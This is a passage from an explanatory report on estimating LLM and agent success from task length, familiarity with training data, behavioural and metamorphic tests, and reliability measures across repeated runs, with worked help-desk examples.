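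The change matters most at high success rates. The table compares the two models for a 27-hour horizon, using a *k* of 0.6, and both columns are extrapolations.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

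Beyond the 50% horizon, the difference reverses, and a falling failure rate gives a higher chance of success than a constant one. On a 54-hour task, the chance is 35% with the falling rate and 25% with the constant rate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives further evidence against a constant rate. It uses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for the systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

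None of this proves that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths but do not show when in a run an agent fails. As Ord noted in 2025, the overall failure rate can also fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model has a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 51% for two-hour tasks, but the model succeeds on 56%, even though its failure rate is constant within each group.

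The cause may matter to a company because the curves disagree at high success rates. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord calculates that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. A company that requires 99% success therefore has to test short tasks directly. To be 95% confident that the model reaches that rate, the company would need to see it complete about 300 varied tasks in a row without a failure.

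### What length leaves out

Task length is useful before a run because someone who knows the work can often estimate it from the request alone. These estimates are rough, though. METR calculated that 80% of its own were within a factor of four of the true length. With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a task estimated at 30 minutes has a predicted 80% chance of success, but if it really takes two hours, the chance is 50%.

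Even an accurate measure of a task's length doesn't show what type of task it is. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, which may be due more to their subject than their length.

Success rates on real work vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents performed on jobs that the company's researchers gave them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

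Real work also has more complications than most tests, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found much lower success on tasks with more of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's results. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-based figures from a general index of capability, and some of the jobs that staff gave the agents may have been impossible. But the direction of the difference agrees with Hong (2026), who reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research organisation Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks.

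An agent's success also depends on the feedback it gets. METR could score its original tasks automatically, and an agent that can run a similar check may find and fix its own mistakes. On a task of the same length without such a check, the agent gets no warning that it has made a mistake.

Task length is also a poor predictor of how much harm an error will do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. A limit on task length would not distinguish those two actions from the other 96.

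### Fitting a curve to a company's own tasks

A company's own records avoid some of these problems because they cover the work it does. For each job, the company needs to record the kind of task, the outcome and an estimate of how long a person would take. The estimate should come before the agent starts, because the length of the run depends partly on whether the agent succeeds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty.

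The best basis for estimating task length is how long people took on past jobs, but records of finished work leave out the jobs that people gave up on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. An LLM can provide cheaper estimates, and *WeirdML time horizons* used them for a set of machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours on those tasks, three times its METR figure, so a company cannot apply a horizon from one set of tasks and estimates to another. It should estimate the length of new requests by the same method it used for its records.

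Suppose the help desk from the earlier example also gives an agent longer jobs, such as drawing up maintenance plans. Its invented log has 100 jobs at each of six lengths:

| Estimated human time | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 |
| 15 minutes | 89 |
| 30 minutes | 80 |
| 1 hour | 67 |
| 2 hours | 50 |
| 4 hours | 33 |

Standard statistical software can fit a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of length. Here the fit gives a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. A company that requires 80% success on even the longest jobs it accepts would set the limit at 30 minutes, or at about 13 minutes if it requires 90%.

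The company should then fit each kind of job separately. If half of the 30-minute jobs are written reports and half are calculations, the 80 successes could be 47 reports and 33 calculations. The agent would succeed at 94% of the reports but only 66% of the calculations, so a single 30-minute limit would be too strict for reports and too lenient for calculations.

Fitting separate curves leaves fewer records for each, and two of METR's methods can help. METR best predicted tasks left out of the fit when it used one slope for all models and a different horizon for each. A company could use one slope for all kinds of job and check whether this improves its predictions. METR also gives less weight to near-duplicates, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To test the curve, the company should leave out whole families of similar jobs, because near-duplicates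 in the fitted data would make the predictions look better than they are.

Like demand ratings, task length separates successes from failures less well when the requests are similar. Across the whole invented log, length has an AUROC of 0.79. If the help desk receives only jobs of 15 minutes to an hour, the AUROC falls to 0.65, even though the curve relating success to length is the same.

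## Measuring how familiar a request is to the model

An estimate of a task's length leaves out whether the model has met anything like the task before. An LLM learns by predicting text, so it should do better on subjects that its training data covers densely. "Familiarity" can mean three different things, and measuring each one takes different data:

- Frequency is how often a fact appears in the training data.
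- Density is how much of the training text resembles the request.
- Distance to verified cases is how far the request lies from those on which someone has already checked the model's answers.

The three measures can disagree. Suppose a technician asks the help desk about a fault code on a machine that went on sale last month. The code never appears in the training data, so its frequency is zero. Many web pages discuss similar faults in similar words, so the density of similar text is high. If the company has already checked 40 answers about the new machine, the request is also close to verified cases.

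Researchers call a request out of distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained or tested on. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that it is harder to tell which requests are out of distribution for a model trained on much of the web.

### Early studies of frequency and density

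*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured frequency by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did.

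People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the number of relevant documents in the training data affects whether a model answers correctly.

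Calculating this count requires the right answer, which is a serious drawback for an indicator. Counting only the documents that mention Dante doesn't require the answer, but among questions whose two subjects appeared together in fewer than five documents, that simpler count did not correlate with accuracy.

Density needs only the request. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, turned each text into an embedding and applied a standard formula, the kernel density estimate:

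density(*q*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *q*)

Here *q* is the request, *x*ᵢ is one of *n* training texts, and *K* is a function that is large when *q* and *x*ᵢ are close and shrinks towards zero as they move apart.

The researchers first added rewordings and exact copies of 1,000 exam questions to the data used to further train Llama 2 7B. Density rose around those questions, and higher density predicted higher accuracy. They then measured density in the unmodified training data of another model, Pythia 6.9B, split into about 3.5 billion passages. They compared it with perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to the model, instead of accuracy. Density around an exam question had no significant relationship with the question's perplexity and only a slight one with the correct answer's. Density therefore works well for detecting leaked test questions, but there is much less evidence that it predicts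 success on ordinary requests.

### Tracing answers to open training data

A few developers publish their training data, so later researchers could search it directly. For *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of training data and counted how often short word sequences from each question and answer appeared. On general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question detected hallucinations with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the answer's average token probability did better on every dataset.

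Combining familiarity measures with token probability helped a little. A small decision tree that used only token probability correctly classified 77.3% of trivia answers as right or wrong. Adding the counts and the probability of the question's wording raised this to 78.1%. On a set of Google searches, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but those results varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on token probability reached 64.2%.

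Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the *LUMOS* framework to study rare facts in the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about very common subjects with their answers about subjects that appear exactly once in the data. Random guessing would score 25%.

| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy on common subjects | Accuracy on subjects that appear once |
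|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Ye and colleagues also found that the largest model scored 80% to 83% on questions written from training texts and 44% on questions about events after the models' release. The 44% is hard to interpret because the researchers removed every recent question that any of the three models could answer without seeing the options. Without this filter, accuracy was 42% on one set of recent questions and 61% on the other. The gap is still at least 19 points, but the old and new questions came from different sources, so exposure during training may not explain the whole gap.

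The paper also reports, on weaker evidence, that models judge their own answers reliably on familiar material and poorly on unfamiliar material. On academic questions from the training data, the largest model judged 84% of its answers correctly, but 83% of those answers were right, so approving all of them would have done almost as well. On the two unfiltered sets of recent questions, it judged 67% and 64% correctly, while always approving or always rejecting, whichever was better for each set, would have scored about 58% and 61%.

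For stronger models, the main difficulty with rare facts is now recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 LLMs on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as recalled only if the model usually answered four separate questions about it correctly.

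Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Rewording the questions had no significant effect, so for these facts the subject's popularity mattered more than matching the original wording. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and a model may never have stored the details of a specialised machine.

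### What a company can measure instead

Most companies cannot see their model's training data, and searching even public data takes a lot of computing time. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to index the subjects in 2.1 terabytes of text.

Page views are an easy-to-obtain substitute for frequency, and they predicted recall in current-style models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. *RPDR* (2026) treats a question as rare if its subject appears less often than a set threshold. A help desk could rank machines by the number sold or the number of public manuals, but this would be a rough guide because a popular machine can have an obscure fault. When a request has no named subject, an LLM can rate how unusual it is, as on ADeLe's atypicality scale.

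A request's distance from verified cases is more useful to most companies than its distance from the training data, because they can build the record of verified cases themselves. Unlike the training data, that record also covers material the model receives with a request, such as a manual.

### A nearest-neighbour method

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, estimate the chance of success from the most similar past requests. The method works with closed models:

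1. Collect past requests with the model's answers, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Split the cases into a reference set, which the system will search, and a training set.
3. Convert every request into an embedding.
4. For each request in the training set, find the 20 most similar requests in the reference set. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.
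5. Record how many of those 20 answers were right and how similar the requests were.
6. Train a simple classifier to predict success from these figures and an uncertainty score.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each new request and give the results to the classifier.

An invented example with five neighbours instead of 20 shows why step 5 records both figures. Request A is about resetting a common fault, and request B is about a hydraulic system that the help desk has rarely covered.

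| Neighbour | Similarity to A | Outcome | Similarity to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | right | 0.41 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 0.38 | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.35 | right |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 0.33 | right |
| 5 | 0.78 | wrong | 0.33 | wrong |
| Average similarity or success rate | 0.85 | 60% | 0.36 | 80% |

Request B has the higher success rate, but its neighbours are hardly related to it, so the 80% is weak evidence. For request A, the company could also give closer cases more weight, as some routers in *LLM Router* (2026) do. If it defines distance as one minus similarity and weights each case by the inverse of its distance, the estimate for A rises from 60% to 71%. Both estimates are rough, since even with 20 neighbours, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

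Mbacke and colleagues tested three GPT-4.1 models on four sets of questions. One comparison isolates most of the neighbours' contribution, because the only other input was the model's stated confidence. Adding the neighbours raised the AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases, but by an average of only about 0.015. The largest gain was from 0.632 to 0.667. The gains were probably small because neighbouring trivia questions share a topic but ask for unrelated facts. Neighbours may help more at a help desk that receives the same few problems every week, but it would have to test this on its own records and have enough of them. The datasets in this study had between about 4,300 and 10,000 questions.

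Methods more elaborate than nearest neighbours seem to add little. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared nearest neighbours with 11 trained routers. On five benchmarks, the trained routers' rankings of models scored at most 0.006 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) also found that nearest neighbours matched or beat more complex routers, and estimated that indexing a million past requests would take under five minutes on one processor core. These findings fit the earlier RouteAlign result, where evidence from similar requests mattered most.

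### Out-of-distribution detectors

A detector needs only examples of valid requests, not marked answers. It scores how unusual a new request is and rejects the request if the score is above a threshold. To reject about 5% of valid requests, a company can set the threshold at the score that 5% of its examples exceed.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of this kind that use the internal activations of open models. One measured how far a request's activations were from the centre of those for valid requests, allowing for how widely the valid ones spread in each direction. Another was a linear classifier trained on both valid and invalid requests.

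| Requests tested | Should the system reject them? | Rejected by distance | Rejected by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation sentences sent to a film-review service | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Banking requests sent to a travel service | Yes | 92% | 94% |
| Banking requests outside a bank service's list | Yes | 18% | 4% |
| Reworded valid banking requests | No | 100% | 13% |
| Ordinary film reviews | No | 5% | 6% |

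Both detectors detected a change of subject but missed most requests that were close to the service's intended use. The distance detector also rejected every reworded request, although the customers' needs had not changed. An LLM had reworded the requests, so the detector may have responded to the LLM's style. A help desk could have the same problem when technicians start using an AI tool to write their questions.

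These detectors measure whether a request is unusual, and an LLM can often answer an unusual request correctly. Until a company has compared a detector's scores with graded answers, it can sensibly respond to a flagged request by checking the answer or collecting more test cases.

### When familiar requests fail

A request can look familiar but differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. Suppose the help desk has 20 correct answers about restarting a press after a fault, and a technician asks how to restart it with the safety guard removed. The wording is almost the same, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is close to 100%, but the usual instructions could injure someone. One precaution is to compare a request only with cases that match it on such details, but the company would have to record those details for each case.

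Embeddings alone are not precise enough to measure how familiar a request is. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) looked for training texts that set the same task as a programming test question in different words. Even among pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% did not set the same task.

The same study shows how memorisation can make a model look more capable than it is. The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data for Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They found at least one match for every question in the MBPP programming benchmark and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No standard method for cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

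Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the half whose reworded versions the model had not seen. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored so close to chance there that the comparison is weak. When reworded questions made up a realistic share of the training data, about 4 in 10,000 items, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were most similar to the questions but did not match any of them produced almost no gain.

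A high success rate on public test questions may therefore not carry over to a company's own requests, even if the two look alike. Verified cases should come from the company's unpublished work, preferably work done after the model was trained.

A claim that appears often in the training data can also be false. Many texts repeat that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so counting them would make the claim look well supported. Zhang and colleagues found that answers with very high counts in the training data were often wrong. *RPDR* notes that a model may confuse rare facts with more popular ones. If a technician has an uncommon version of a machine, for instance, the model may describe the best-selling version, and that wrong answer would look more familiar than the correct one.

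### Tasks for which familiarity matters

Familiarity predicts success best when a model has to recall a fact without looking it up. The link weakens or disappears when the system supplies the relevant text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing each answer, accuracy fell as the number of relevant training documents rose. They suggest that questions about rare subjects are easier on average once the text is available. The accuracy of a help desk that looks up the relevant manual page should therefore depend far more on the quality of its retrieval than on how popular the machine is.

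Familiarity also adds less when a model can work out the answer. Ye and colleagues gave the largest OLMo 2 model school-level mathematics problems, some of which were in its training data:

| Set of problems | In the training data? | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training questions | Yes | 90.1% |
| MetaMath | Yes | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, test questions | No | 87.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic, with changed names and numbers | No | 83.4% |
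| GSM1K, newly written | No | 82.4% |

The model solved a larger share of every unseen set than of MetaMath, which it had seen, so difficulty mattered more than exposure. Exposure may still explain some of the 3-to-8-point gap between the GSM8K training questions and the unseen sets. The unseen problems are also of a familiar type, so the results don't show how the model would do on a new kind. For calculations like these, a company would probably learn more from the demands and length of a request than from its familiarity.

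## Testing behaviour across repeats, rewordings and required properties

Demand ratings, task length and familiarity estimate the chance of success from the request. A company can also use behavioural testing, which Huang and colleagues suggested, to examine what the model does with the request. A program can often check whether an answer has the required properties without an answer key. Huang's team thought this might filter out at least the clearly unreasonable answers, such as the same meaningless sentence repeated over and over.

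### Three types of behavioural test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems using only their inputs and outputs. Testers list the abilities that a job requires, such as understanding negation, and write up to three types of test for each ability. The help desk from the earlier examples could use all three:

| Type of test | Help-desk example | What counts as a failure |
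|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | Fill in "What does fault code __ mean?" with 50 codes from the manual | The answer differs from the manual |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the answer | Ask which seal fits a pump, then change the technician's name | The part number changes |
| Directional expectation: a change that should move the answer in a known direction | Ask how long a tank takes to drain, then halve the pump's flow rate | The time does not go up |

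Only the minimum functionality tests require testers to supply the right answers, which is easy because the cases are simple. The other two types compare a model's answers with each other, so testers can run them on any request in the company's records.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested systems much weaker than today's LLMs, but their results show that a model can have a high average score and still fail every test of a particular kind. One model detected duplicate questions with 91.3% accuracy on a standard benchmark, but failed every test that paired a question such as "How can I become more optimistic?" with one about becoming "less pessimistic". Google's commercial service for rating sentiment changed its classification in 20.8% of cases when the testers changed only a place name. In 34.6% of cases, it rated a message as more positive after they added a negative phrase.

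In a user study, people using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. But passing the tests proves little, because a model can handle every simple case and still fail on harder ones, or recommend the same wrong seal to every technician.

### Relations between answers

Invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic relations, rules that link the outputs for related inputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine such relations with LLMs. Testers start with a source input, change it to produce a follow-up input, run the model on both and check the rule. In symbols, with *f* as the model:

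Rᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. For the draining tank, Rᵢ is "the second pump is half as fast" and Rₒ is "the second time is twice as long". Suppose the tank holds 1,200 litres. The right answers are then 30 minutes at 40 litres a minute and 60 minutes at 20. The table shows four possible pairs of answers.

| Answer at 40 litres a minute | Answer at 20 litres a minute | Relation | Truth |
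|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Holds | Both right |
| 30 minutes | 45 minutes | Broken | Second answer wrong |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Broken | Second answer wrong |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | Holds | Both wrong |

If two answers violate a required relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. When the relation holds, either answer could still be right or wrong, as the last row shows.

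Relations can also involve sets of results. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for testing LLMs that turn questions into database queries. It narrows a question and checks that the new results are a subset of the old ones, or rewords the question and checks that the results are the same. If the help desk's system reports 480 repairs last year but 510 repairs to presses in the same year, at least one query is wrong, even though both ran without an error.

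These tests depend on the relation being valid. Zheng and colleagues give the example that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a positive film review should not change its label. But if the system gives a score instead, the score may rightly go up. Similarly, changing a factory's location should not change the recommended motor, unless the new country has a different mains voltage.

### How well broken relations predict errors

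Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran the largest experiment, in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations from earlier work and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are all old models now. Most of the relations required the answer to stay the same after a change such as a synonym, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. Of 561,267 test groups, each usually a pair of inputs, 18% broke the relation.

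The inputs came from datasets with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's original answer was right. The shares below are rounded averages:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

If a company treated a broken relation as a warning about the original answer, it would catch 10 of every 37 wrong answers, or 27%. It would also flag 11 of every 64 right answers, or 17%. Even this modest difference nearly disappears within each task, as a calculation from the paper's figures shows:

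| Task | Relation broken when the original answer was wrong | Relation broken when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 13% | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 21% | 18% |
| Rating sentiment | 28% | 27% |
| Naming the relationship between two things in a text | 34% | 31% |

The overall difference arises mainly because the last task had both the most wrong answers and the most broken relations. Within a task, a single broken relation gave almost no indication of whether the original answer was correct. One reason is that a model often gives the same wrong answer to both inputs. Another is that many of the changes damage the text, so the model may answer the original correctly and fail only on the damaged version.

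These averages cover 36 relations of very different quality, and a company could choose better ones for its own work. But the averages suggest that metamorphic testing is more useful for finding which kinds of request a model handles badly than for deciding whether to accept a single answer.

The tests also raise false alarms. The researchers examined 967 broken relations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a change that altered the input too much or too little. In one case, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about Chile's capital hard to understand. In the question-answering task, 31% of false alarms occurred because the comparison software did not recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

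Results also vary randomly between runs. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in at least six. Repeating a test therefore helps identify chance failures, but it doesn't remove false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. Of these false alarms, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

Relations look more promising when they test the content of an answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) presents MetaQA, which rewrites a model's answer with synonyms and antonyms and checks whether the model's responses remain logically consistent. The paper compares it with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among repeated samples. For the small Mistral-7B model, MetaQA had an F1 score of 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT 0.205, where 1 would mean perfect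 error detection. MetaQA also did better on the other three models, mostly because it caught more wrong answers. Still, a score of 0.435 means that it missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

### Is rewording a separate indicator?

Asking the same question in several ways resembles asking it several times, and researchers often treat both as measures of uncertainty. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the rewording of prompts among its uncertainty methods. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes the connection explicit by dividing a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

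total uncertainty = uncertainty within each wording + uncertainty between wordings

Suppose the help desk words a question about a leaking pump in five ways. For three wordings the model always recommends a new seal, and for the other two it always recommends a new valve. Repeating any one wording would give the same recommendation every time. All of the uncertainty is between wordings, so rewording a question can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

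The gain depends on how the answers are compared. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks. They compared agreement among repeated answers with agreement among answers to reworded questions. They also tested their own method, C3, which puts an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before the question. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with a remark about tourists at a castle. C3 samples 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measures how much the two sets differ. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct.

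| Benchmark | Repeats | Rewordings | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| School-level statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Python programs | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

Simple agreement across rewordings did slightly worse than agreement across repeats on every benchmark, perhaps because some rewordings changed the meaning of the question. C3 beat agreement across repeats by an average of 0.04. But it needs 60 answers per question, so part of its advantage could come from the extra samples.

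The evidence favours treating rewording as another way to estimate uncertainty. Rewording a prompt can reveal inconsistent answers that repeating it would not, but both methods can miss errors that a model makes consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Sonnet errors recurred in all three further samples. Such errors may also recur when the prompt is reworded.

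Relations that require the answer to change in a particular way are different, because they use knowledge about the task. A model that always answers 30 minutes for the draining tank, whatever the pump's speed, looks perfectly certain by any measure of agreement, but it breaks the directional relation. A company that wants evidence uncertainty scores don't provide should therefore start with relations like this one.

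### Checks on a single answer

Some required properties can be checked on one answer, without running the model again. The checks that need the least computation are fixed rules about format and arithmetic. The help desk's software could confirm that a part number is in the catalogue, that the items in a quotation add up to the total and that a pressure is within the machine's limits. The software can apply these rules to every answer, but they cannot detect a part number that is in the catalogue but belongs to the wrong part, or wrong prices that have been added up correctly.

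When the answer is a program, the company can run it. This finds crashes and wrong results, but only on inputs the tests cover. If no tests exist, one method in Zheng's survey rewords the request to obtain several programs, runs them all on the same random inputs and looks for differences in their results. This method cannot detect a misunderstanding that all the programs share.

An answer based on documents can be checked against them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this would have helped. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

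MetaRAG, another method in the survey, automates such a comparison. It splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each one with synonyms and antonyms, and checks the versions against the retrieved text. The text should support the synonym versions and contradict the antonym versions. This check cannot detect that the manual is out of date, that the search returned the manual for a different machine, or that the answer left out an important warning.

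A second model can judge properties that no simple rule covers, such as whether an explanation addresses the question, but it can be wrong too. Zheng and colleagues report on Metamon, which uses an LLM to find cases where a program's behaviour doesn't match its documentation. On 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, 72% of the mismatches it reported were real, but it found only 48% of those that existed. A judge may also share the first model's errors, as Yin warned.

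All four checks are more useful for rejecting answers than for approving them, because an answer that breaks a valid rule is wrong, but one that passes may still contain another kind of error.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent takes actions as well as giving answers, so its behaviour can vary in more ways. It may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, or stop working when a database's date format changes. Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of variation in 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not cover the latest models.

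The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis used only the 26 verified ones.

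Each model went through six kinds of test:

- Repeats: the agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in choosing tokens, to zero where the model allowed it.
- Rewordings: GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors.
- Faults: 20% of the agent's calls to tools ran into a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.
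- Changed environment: the tools returned the same information with different field names, date formats or structure.
- Confidence: after each task, the agent rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100.
- Safety: GPT-4o read the record of each task and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

From these tests, Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve measures in four groups. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The main formulas are:

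| Group | Formula |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) |

The consistency group also measures whether the agent takes similar actions in each run, whether it takes them in the same order and how much its costs vary. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. For example, if 10% of tasks involve a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the safety score is 0.95, which looks reassuring even if one of those violations deleted a customer's records.

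### What repeated runs reveal

The formula for outcome consistency gives these scores for a single task:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, while no successes give a perfect score of 1. The score measures only whether the outcome is the same each time, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

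A company may care more about whether an agent succeeds on every run of a task than about its average accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on a task will pass all of five independent runs 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Average accuracy over many tasks is not enough to calculate this. For example, an agent A might always solve the same 60% of tasks and never solve the rest, while an agent B has a 60% chance on every task. Both average 60%, but A would pass all five runs on 60% of tasks and B on about 8%.

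| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent A has a sharp capability boundary. Once the company has learned which tasks are inside it, the company can give those to the agent and send the others elsewhere. Sorting the tasks would not help with Agent B, because each has the same chance of failure. The company could only check the results and perhaps let the agent retry failed tasks.

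### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even at temperature zero. The agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because they failed some tasks every time.

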